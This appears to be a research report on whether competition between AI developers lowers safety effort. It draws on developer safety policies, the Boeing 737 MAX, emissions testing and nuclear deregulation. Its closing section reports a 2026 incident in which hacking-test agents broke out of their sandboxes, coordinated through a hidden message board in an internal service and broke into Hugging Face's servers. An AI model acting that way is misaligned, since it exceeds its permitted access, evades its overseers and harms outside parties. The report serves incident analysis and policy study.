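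Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% risk than at 60%. They found no difference (a standardised effect of −0.03, when 0.2 usually counts as small). A separate test of how much risk each person liked to take didn't predict their choices either. People did choose Unsafe more often in the 10% group, with standardised effects of 0.34 and 0.32 against the other two groups. However, the researchers added that group after seeing the first results, and it had a different mix of people. South Africans made up 69% of it, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the difference may not be due to the risk alone.

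The rival's last move was a better predictor. In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The size of this effect is uncertain. For players who had just chosen Safe, the odds were about 1.9 times as high in the main analysis, but 1.3 times as high in a model that allows for some pairs being more reckless overall. The second estimate was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

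The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people less safe, is weaker still. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter (p = 0.048). If the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round, the effect is smaller and could easily be chance (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose it again. All of these results come from analyses the researchers chose after their original predictions failed, and they warn against reading the results as cause and effect.

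The experiment gives some support to the idea that people match a rival's recklessness, and less to the idea that being behind makes them reckless. If companies behave the same way, one developer's visible caution might encourage some caution in others, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

The experiment doesn't test whether racing lowers safety effort, because it had no comparison group playing the same game without a rival. Earlier experiments on contests, which Fernández Domingos and Han review, come closer to testing this. People often took more risks when the winner took most of the reward or when they had little chance of winning, but the results depended on the rules and on who was playing.

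This game was also very different from running an AI company. The players were competing for £2, knew their exact risk and could harm only themselves. An AI company has to guess at the risk, and much of the harm would fall on other people, which may make it less careful than the players were. But it also has to consider lawyers, regulators and its reputation, and its staff can object. The game is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a company.

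### OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires a model with "High" capability, such as one that could help people make a biological weapon, to have adequate safeguards before release. But it allows OpenAI to lower this requirement if another developer releases such a system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

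OpenAI's stated reason is that a rival's unsafe release would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. If anyone can get instructions for a weapon from one company's model, a second company prevents less harm by refusing to give them. This argument is reasonable for misuse but weaker for accidents, because a second badly controlled system could cause an accident of its own.

The condition that OpenAI's safety standards stay higher than its rival's is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. It would probably work if every developer had the same clause, since none could go below the others. But a single developer with no such policy could set a very low standard, and OpenAI could then lower its own to just above that. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it came out.

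The clause explicitly links OpenAI's safety standards to competition, but it only permits the company to lower them and doesn't show that OpenAI has done so. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Rivals can also affect OpenAI's standards without the clause, because the company's safety advisory group considers what other companies have released when it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough.

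According to Fortune, the same update did drop one requirement outright, which was to test whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that other policies would cover it. OpenAI didn't mention competition in its explanation, though it may have played a part.

### Shorter testing

A few days before OpenAI published that framework, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had sharply cut the time for safety testing. Eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had days to evaluate o3, a model released that month, compared with six months for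 GPT-4 in 2023. The *Financial Times*' sources said OpenAI was trying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester called the approach "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

The length of testing matters because some problems take time to find. Windows Central relays one person's account that testers discovered dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 two months into their work. It also recalls an earlier report about GPT-4o, released in 2024, in which a source said OpenAI had sent out launch party invitations before the safety team had run its tests. That suggests that a launch date limited the time for testing, but not that a rival determined the date.

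OpenAI disputed that faster testing meant worse testing. According to The Decoder, it said that automation had made testing quicker and that the versions its testers saw were nearly identical to the ones it released. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company also said it had built automated tests to keep up with its models, which it could now improve more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It said experts would still do slower "deep dives" to check that those tests measured the right things.

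The safety report OpenAI published with o3 shows that the company did some of this testing. Its safety advisory group reviewed the results and concluded that o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, were below the "High" level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. Some of City AM's sources had said that OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for biological weapons risks. The report doesn't settle whether they were right, because the tests it describes may not have been thorough.

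OpenAI probably spent less time testing each model in 2025 than in 2023, but it's less clear that it did less safety work. An automated test can do in an hour what once took a team weeks, and an update to a model that testers already know needs less checking than a new model. The evidence that competition was the cause comes from anonymous insiders, who were well placed to know but may have had complaints about the company. OpenAI's explanation and the insiders' could both be true, since competition may be why OpenAI wanted to release models so often.

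### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had said since 2023 that it would not train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it could keep the risks at an acceptable level. This implied that it would pause if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now commits to some measures whatever its rivals do, and lists others that it thinks the whole industry should adopt but won't promise to adopt alone.

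The policy gives competition as the reason. If one careful developer paused while others continued, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. An Anthropic executive similarly told *TIME*, as Semafor reports, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But the policy also says that the situation Anthropic fears "has not yet arisen", so the company changed its promise because of what it expected competition to do.

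In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too. It had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove that they could help someone build a weapon, and stronger models were out before longer laboratory studies could finish. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the strictest safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for any company to build alone. These problems would exist without commercial rivals, but a company without rivals could deal with them by waiting. A company with rivals risks falling behind if it waits, so competition probably matters here too.

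Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund describe the history of its escape clause in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From October 2024 it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause, and they add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive measures or even a pause.

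They also stress that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place. The old policy set a high standard for future models, which Anthropic could lower if rivals didn't keep up. The new policy sets a lower standard, which Anthropic will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. For example, protecting more advanced models against theft by foreign governments used to be a commitment and is now only a recommendation to the industry.

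An appendix to the policy sets out how Anthropic will respond to its competitors. If it has a significant lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it still has that lead. This resembles the result in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. If all the relevant competitors can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will match them, delaying if necessary. According to the contents page of a later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had revised the policy four more times by July 2026 and still had an appendix on competitors.

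Anthropic says in its own policy that competition weakened one of its safety commitments, which is the best evidence so far that this has happened. But this is the company's own account of its motives, and blaming rivals is more flattering than admitting that a promise had become too expensive. The policy change also doesn't show that Anthropic reduced its current safety work. The company can still choose to slow down without the promise, and its chief executive said in November 2026 that it would.

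### Does safety sell?

Competition could also make developers more careful. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out the usual economic argument. Customers who can tell which products are safe will pay more for them, and an unsafe product can expose its maker to reputational damage, lawsuits or stricter regulation. Cutting corners to be first may also gain a company little, since later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

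Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, expected these incentives to be weaker in AI than in most industries. Customers can't judge the safety of a complex model, just as passengers can't check an aircraft's software. Markets also do little to protect people who never bought the product. The paper's example is a brake fault, which endangers pedestrians as well as the driver. On this reasoning, competition should lead companies to sell models that don't delete customers' files or leak their data, but it gives them much less reason to prevent a rare catastrophe that would mostly harm people who aren't their customers.

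Anthropic has long made a different argument, based more on imitation than on customers. It hoped to start a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a stronger safety standard and its rivals feel pressure to match it. Some evidence suggests this happened. Within months of Anthropic's first safety policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have followed since. Anthropic says some companies have also introduced filters like its own against requests for help with biological weapons. It adds that it was able to introduce stricter safeguards in May 2025 without help from governments or rivals.

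The timing fits Anthropic's account, but the company is judging its own influence, and a policy document takes little effort to write. Some of the companies that followed may have been preparing for laws that require such documents. The filters are better evidence because a company has to build and maintain them.

Imitation can also weaken standards. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 policy as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adopting its new public reports. OpenAI added its clause about less careful rivals six months after Anthropic broadened its escape clause, although there is no evidence that OpenAI copied Anthropic.

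Restraint that puts a developer at a disadvantage would be better evidence than imitation. Anthropic called the cost of its May 2025 safeguards reasonable, so they don't show what a developer would do if caution were expensive. A developer would show that it was willing to give up some capability to reduce a danger if it removed material about cyberattacks from its training data to limit misuse, knowing that its model would then score lower on hacking tests. The same developer might still refuse a delay that let a rival overtake it, and the formal models predict that willingness to accept such delays will disappear.

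### What data would settle it

Most of this evidence concerns promises, and the reports about testing cover one company at a few points in time. To find out whether safety effort has fallen, researchers would need to know how much money, staff and computing power each developer devotes to safety and to capabilities each year. Both the total devoted to safety and its share matter, because a company that doubled its safety budget while quadrupling the rest would be doing more safety work but might still be falling behind the dangers it was creating.

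For each model, a developer could publish the date when testers first got access, whether they had the final version, how many hours people and automated systems spent on the tests, and the release date. It could also list the serious problems and when each was discovered, including those discovered after release. Readers could use these records to check OpenAI's defence. A short test is good enough if automated tests catch nearly everything in the first few days, but not if serious problems keep turning up in the second month, as one reportedly did with GPT-4.

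To show that competition caused the shorter testing, researchers would also need to compare similar upgrades from the same company to see whether it tested for less time when a rival was about to launch. Automation improves gradually, so it wouldn't explain why testing repeatedly got shorter just before rivals' launches and longer again afterwards. Internal messages about why a company chose or moved a release date would also help, and a court or regulator could demand them.

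## Whether competition has caused accidents in other industries

Some older industries have the kind of records that would settle the question for AI. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure collected about 600,000 pages of documents from Boeing, airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft as safe. The committee's Democratic staff set out the findings in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). A single case can show how rivalry might lead to an accident, but finding out whether it usually does requires comparing many firms.

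### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Boeing's main rival, Airbus, launched the A320neo, an existing airliner with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. In January 2011 the head of Boeing's airliner business told staff that he saw no good business case for putting new engines on the 737, and that Boeing would probably build a new small aircraft instead. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. By August Boeing had launched the 737 MAX, a 737 with new engines. One analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, against $10 billion for a new aircraft.

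The new engines were larger and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing corrected for this with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could force an aircraft that was flying normally into a dive.

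Boeing also wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without training in a simulator. It had agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. With Southwest's orders and options, that came to between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The House committee found that the goal of avoiding simulators affected how Boeing handled safety questions for years:

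- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA.
- In 2013 staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact".
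- The same year, managers rejected an extra airspeed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training.
- In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later the FAA let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed to this didn't know about the change.

The schedule was tight too, and managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from its testing of the aircraft's electronics to save money. In June 2018 a senior supervisor at the factory, Ed Pierson, warned that pressure to build aircraft faster was harming quality. He later testified that he told the 737's general manager the military would have halted production, and that the manager replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization."

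In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot riding in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the motor MCAS was using. They landed safely, but the captain didn't record this step in the maintenance log. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 the same kind of fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157 more, for a total of 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

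The committee identified five causes, only one of which was competition with Airbus. The others were wrong assumptions about how pilots would react, Boeing's concealment of what it knew, conflicts of interest among the Boeing employees who checked designs on the FAA's behalf, and Boeing's influence over FAA managers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the respondents who did these checks said they felt "undue pressure". At least four of the employees who did these checks knew about the test pilot's slow response, and the committee found no evidence that any of them reported it.

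### What changed at Boeing afterwards

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. Boeing had changed MCAS so that it compared both sensors and wouldn't keep pushing the nose down, and pilots now had to train in a simulator. In December Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without the pilot's input. It also gives the FAA more say over which company employees check designs on its behalf, and penalises managers who pressure them.

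One part of the law soon conflicted with Boeing's commercial interests. It barred the FAA, from the end of 2022, from certifying any new airliner without a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Boeing's other aircraft had such a system, but the 737 did not, and two new versions of the MAX were not going to be certified in time. Boeing's chief executive said the company might cancel the larger one. Congress lifted the deadline for both, on condition that Boeing add other safety features to the whole MAX fleet.

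MCAS caused no crashes in the five years after the MAX returned to service, but Boeing's factory problems continued. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. Nobody died. The FAA capped production at 38 aircraft a month, and raised the cap to 42 in October 2025. A group of experts set up under the 2020 law reported in 2024 that Boeing's managers and its other staff had very different views of the company's safety culture. So Congress fixed much of what had gone wrong in certification, but did less about the factory pressure that Pierson had described.

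### Studies that compare many firms

The clearest evidence that competition can corrupt safety checks comes from New York State, which licenses private garages to carry out mandatory car emissions tests at a fixed price. Owners whose cars fail are 11% less likely to come back the next year, so a garage that fails a car may lose the owner's future repair business. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 testing stations from 2007 to 2010. Each extra station within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after they adjusted for the car's model, age and mileage. Since 7% of cars fail, each extra competitor meant that about one in a hundred cars that should have failed passed instead.

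That is a small effect, but the details suggest that cheating causes it. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, didn't become more lenient when other stations were nearby. Stations in their first year of business responded to nearby competitors about four times as strongly as established ones. Cheating was also easier on cars built before 2001, because the rules let them be tested with more of their computer's self-checks incomplete after a mechanic had erased a fault. For those cars each extra competitor added 0.25 points, and for newer cars it added almost nothing. So a slightly stricter test seems to have removed most of the effect of competition.

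Researchers using statistical models of measured emissions and competition found a similar pattern among carmakers, linking fierce competition to more cheating, according to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*. In both cases, buyers got something they wanted while other people were exposed to the pollution.

Drug approvals provide some evidence that rushed safety checks miss dangers, but they don't show that competition causes the rush, because the regulator had no competitor. A 1992 law set deadlines for the US drug regulator to decide on new medicines, and the regulator began to make many decisions just before the deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds that a company would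 later withdraw a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for those approved near the deadline. So few drugs were withdrawn that the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8. The regulator's staff disputed some of the data, but Carpenter and other colleagues found the same general pattern in a 2012 paper.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that those with lower profits had more accidents. This was particularly true of the small and midsize airlines in the group. Fatal accidents were too rare to analyse alone, at about one per airline every six years, so she counted every accident that caused death, serious injury or substantial damage. She compared each year's accidents with the previous year's profits, so that the cost of the accidents couldn't explain the lower profits.

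However, a later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University, found that accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target (BYU News, *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*). For every 10% that an airline's results were above or below its target, the chance of an accident fell by 7%. Madsen doubted that anyone consciously decides to cut safety spending to reach a target. The two studies measure different things, since an airline can be very profitable and still be just short of its goal. Neither measures competition itself, and profits can also fall because of a recession or expensive fuel.

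### Where competition did no visible harm

Until 1978 a US government board controlled airlines' fares and routes. After Congress ended these controls, the accident rate kept falling. In Rose's sample it was about three accidents per million departures from 1980 to 1986. Many people had expected airlines to save money on safety. McKenzie's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* quotes the lawyer Paul Stephen Dempsey, who wrote in 1990 that "intense price competition" had harmed safety.

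This doesn't prove that competition was harmless. Aircraft and air traffic control were improving, and deregulation affected the whole industry at once, so nobody knows how quickly the accident rate would have fallen without deregulation. Rose warned that her results don't count for or against deregulation, because judging it would require knowing how much it reduced profits and whether airlines had been spending too much or too little on safety before. Still, if price competition had made flying much more dangerous, the effect ought to have shown up in the accident rate.

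Nuclear power provides a better comparison, because only part of the industry changed. Around 2000, US utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to sell electricity at market prices, while the other half stayed under price regulation. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared how safety changed in the two groups over the same period. The plants that were sold had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also produced more electricity, which one might expect to cause more incidents.

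Hausman's explanation is that a safety problem can shut a plant down for a long time, during which it earns nothing. Under price regulation, utilities could largely pass their costs on to customers, so an outage hurt them less. Maintenance that keeps a reactor running also tends to keep it safe.

The evidence that safety improved is weaker than the evidence that it didn't get worse. A critique, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected several problems in the data and methods and found that the sales had a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. Without 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Hausman points out that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly. Fires and shutdowns probably rise and fall with that risk, but a plant could reduce both and still be unprepared for a rare disaster. She adds that her result depends on a regulator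 strong enough to close an unsafe plant, and that it may not hold for a plant about to close permanently, whose owner has little future income to protect.

### Why competition was more dangerous in some industries

The industries differ in ways that could explain these results:

| | Could buyers judge safety? | Who checked? | What did unsafe conduct cost the firm? | What did caution cost the firm? |
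|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Hardly | Partly Boeing's own staff | A huge loss, but years later | Large orders lost to Airbus |
| Emissions tests | Many wanted leniency | State auditors | Little, unless caught | Customers lost to a nearby station |
| Airlines after 1978 | Hardly | The FAA | Damages, insurance and lost passengers | Higher costs |
| Nuclear plants | No | A regulator able to close plants | Lost income during every outage | Maintenance costs |

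Buyers' ability to judge safety doesn't explain why results were good in some industries and bad in others. People buying electricity don't know which reactor it came from, and Ian Savage, an economist who studies transport safety, notes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, even though it is arguably the most important thing they offer. He argues that market failures leave the mainstream airlines about equally safe. Inspection alone doesn't explain the difference either. New York audited every testing station at least once in 2010 and revoked or suspended 175 licences that year, but stations with more competitors were still more lenient.

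How much a company loses by being cautious seems to matter more. A nuclear plant that stops for repairs loses income, but it can sell just as much electricity when it restarts. Boeing could have lost an airline to Airbus for decades, because an airline that has trained its pilots and mechanics on one kind of aircraft has good reason to keep buying it. Boeing's position was therefore closer to a race, though the loser would still have had plenty of customers.

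How soon a firm loses money from its mistakes also matters. The MAX crashes cost Boeing far more than the simulator training would have, so it had a strong financial reason to avoid them. But Boeing would bear that cost only if something unlikely went wrong, while delay or extra training would have cost it money immediately. A reactor owner loses money from poor maintenance much more often, because small faults interrupt production. Four cases are too few to show which of these differences matters most.

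Frontier AI developers resemble both Boeing and the nuclear plants in some ways. By Askell and colleagues' argument, customers push developers to fix everyday faults but give them much less reason to prevent a rare catastrophe. Developers also do much of their own testing for severe dangers, as Boeing did. The nuclear evidence is therefore reassuring about frequent faults, but much less so about a catastrophe that has never happened.

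### Accidents without a race

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that certain technologies would have disasters even if nobody hurried. These are systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, small faults can combine in ways that the designers never imagined and the operators can't understand at the time. Tight coupling means that one step follows another so quickly that nobody can stop the process and think. A university is complex, but a mistake in one department rarely disrupts the others. A nuclear reactor is both complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow expected reactors to have serious accidents however well people ran them.

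Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. A valve stuck open, and a light in the control room led the operators to think it had closed. They reduced the emergency cooling because another instrument suggested the reactor had too much water. Each of these faults would have been manageable alone. He also warned that extra safety devices can make such accidents more likely, because they make the system harder to understand.

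One objection is that even this accident may have been foreseeable. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins has pointed out that a similar valve had stuck open at another American plant, Davis-Besse, in 1977, and that operators there had also been misled. Engineers noticed the danger, but the warning never reached the staff at Three Mile Island. On this view, management failed, and better communication could have prevented the accident. The theory is also hard to test, because Perrow gave no precise way to measure complexity or coupling.

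Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, objected that some organisations that do dangerous work hardly ever have disasters. They studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity companies, and called them high-reliability organisations. These organisations train constantly, keep spare staff and equipment, and investigate small mistakes before they turn into large ones. In an emergency, the person who knows most about the problem can take charge, whatever their rank.

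Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories on the US nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The military had strong reasons to prevent an accident, but he found a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, and set off an alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and signalled that war had started, so pilots went to their nuclear-armed aircraft. An officer stopped them before they took off. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted this history better, although there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion.

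Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised both sides for confusing safety with reliability. A system can be dangerous even when every part works as its designers intended. The MCAS software, for example, did what Boeing had designed it to do when it received a false reading. Leveson argues that engineers should look for dangerous designs before anything fails, and that complex systems can be safe.

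If Perrow is right, slowing the AI race would not prevent every serious accident, especially once many agents act on one another's output faster than people can follow. But racing could make such accidents more common, because a hurried company adds features before anyone understands the existing ones and has less time to investigate small failures. The Berkeley research also suggests that racing could add risk. It shows that people can run some dangerous systems safely, but not that they could do so in a race, because the organisations it studied were mostly public bodies or monopolies. These could afford spare staff and constant training without worrying that a rival would overtake them.

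### How to tell whether a race caused an accident

Investigators can find a message about a deadline after almost any industrial accident, because companies have deadlines for everything. Schedule pressure can also exist without a race. NASA was under pressure to keep launching when it overruled engineers' objections and lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, though no competitor was about to take its place. Evidence on the following points would make a better case that a race was to blame:

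1. A particular decision removed a safeguard or added a danger, and the accident would probably not have happened otherwise.
2. The people who made the decision had a safer option.
3. Records from before the accident show that they were worried about a rival.
4. Similar organisations usually chose the safer option when they had no close rival, or the same organisation did so when it was under less pressure.

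The 737 MAX meets some of these conditions. Boeing responded to competition from Airbus by updating the 737 rather than building a new aircraft, and without that decision there would have been no MCAS on the MAX. Boeing could also have told pilots about MCAS and trained them in simulators. The records show that it avoided this to limit costs and certification work, and competing with Airbus for sales helps explain why those costs mattered so much.

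Boeing's reliance on a single sensor for MCAS is harder to blame on competition, because nothing in the House committee's main findings shows that Boeing did it out of fear of Airbus. The aircraft already had a second sensor. In 2015 a Boeing employee who checked designs for the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable if one sensor failed, so the danger was foreseeable, unlike in one of Perrow's normal accidents.

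Comparisons with other projects also give mixed evidence. Boeing's 787, an entirely new aircraft begun years before the A320neo appeared, had battery fires in 2013, and investigators again found flawed safety assumptions and weak FAA oversight. Current and former employees told the House committee that Boeing had put finance ahead of engineering since it merged with another manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997. From 2013 to 2019, Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares, more than four times the estimated cost of a new aircraft. Airbus faced the same competition, and the A320neo has had no comparable crashes, but Airbus had started first and had less reason to rush.

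The fairest conclusion is that competition made the MAX crashes more likely, but that a better-run company could have faced the same competition without them. For an industry as a whole, the question is easier to state in numbers. If racing raises the hazard from $h_0$ to $h_1$, the share of accidents in that industry that are due to racing is roughly

$$1 - \frac{h_0}{h_1}.$$

If racing doubles the risk of an accident, it causes half of the accidents that happen, and if it adds 10% to the risk, it causes only about one in eleven. For drugs approved near a deadline, the odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that the deadline caused about 82% of the later safety withdrawals, if the link is causal. But the plausible range is 23% to 96%, so even a study of many drugs leaves a lot of doubt. After a single AI accident, investigators would have no such rate to calculate and would have to rely on the company's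 records. They would also need to know which safeguard could have prevented the accident, and they may not be able to find that out with current AI models.

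## What a large AI failure could look like and whether anyone could learn from it

How much investigators could learn would depend on the kind of accident. Some would leave a full record and an obvious suspect, while others might leave people arguing for years about whether AI had played any part. The main candidates for a large AI failure are a faulty update to self-driving cars, a power or air travel outage, a financial collapse, and agents that escape their developer's control. Ordinary software failures give a rough idea of how the first three might go, and since July 2026 there has been a real case of escaped agents.

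### Cars, power grids and markets

One of Wooldridge's examples was a deadly software update for self-driving cars. An operator can send the same update to its whole fleet, whereas human drivers rarely all make the same mistake on the same day. Suppose 5,000 cars each drive 150 miles a day, and a faulty update causes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles, or 75 errors on the first day. If one in ten errors kills somebody and the operator takes the cars off the road after that day, seven or eight people die. About 110 people die on American roads every day, but these deaths would stand out because the cars had all failed in the same way. A carmaker with driving software in millions of private cars could do more damage, although carmakers usually send an update to a small group of cars first.

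Investigators would probably find the cause quickly. The cars record what their sensors detected, so engineers could replay the scene with the old software and the new. But the lesson might apply only to road vehicles, because people can learn little about the dangers of frontier models from a fault in one company's driving software.

An outage could affect far more people. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. In August 2003 about 50 million people in the US and Canada lost electricity, most of them for less than two days, after a software fault disabled the alarms in an Ohio control room. Researchers later attributed about 90 deaths in New York City to that blackout. An AI agent managing part of a grid could make a similar mistake, or agents could break into its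 systems from outside. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), more capable AI could put public utilities, financial firms, hospitals and communications systems at greater risk.

People notice a blackout within minutes, but finding the cause takes longer. CrowdStrike identified its mistake within hours, because one company had changed one file. The American and Canadian governments took eight months to publish their final report on the 2003 blackout, whose causes included untrimmed trees and software faults. If an AI system had been in the control room, investigators would also need to know why it acted as it did and whether an intruder had interfered with it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that essential institutions relying on the same models may fail together. That would do more harm, but the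 common cause would be easier to spot.

Financial failures can be faster still. In 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes after installing faulty software. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices were briefly down about 9% on the day but recovered most of the sudden fall within half an hour. An AI-driven collapse might start as quickly if many funds used similar models that all sold the same assets at once. Millions of people could lose their jobs or savings over the following months and years.

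It would also be the hardest of these accidents to blame on AI. Regulators took nearly five months to explain the flash crash. Five years after it, prosecutors charged a London trader with contributing to it, and economists still disagree about how much he mattered. A deeper crash would also involve bad loans and panic, and the public might well blame the banks. (A collapse in the share prices of AI companies could hurt just as many people, but it wouldn't be an AI accident, since no AI system would have failed.)

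Escaped agents might waste some computing power, disable systems that hospitals depend on, or in the worst case spread until nobody could stop them. They can act within hours. Tracing the cause would depend on what records the developer kept.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given software with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The damage that followed involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, did most of the damage.

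In its technical report, OpenAI traces the trouble back to training runs two months earlier:

- On 8 May an agent without internet access couldn't finish its task, so it tried to get online through an internal service that supplied software packages. On 12 May another agent left a note in the same service asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the service into a message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet. Around then an internal team noticed an agent using the board and cases of forbidden internet access.
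- On 26 June agents gained an administrator's powers over the service. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw the message board, but decided that they didn't need to stop the test.
- On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the service. Responders discovered the next day that agents had taken it over, so they shut it down and closed the gaps they knew about. The leaders in charge didn't realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

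On 8 July agents found another way out and started a new message board. OpenAI later let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour, two from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test used the board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

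The attack began after an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face that users had left exposed on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach. On 16 July the company announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it didn't know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

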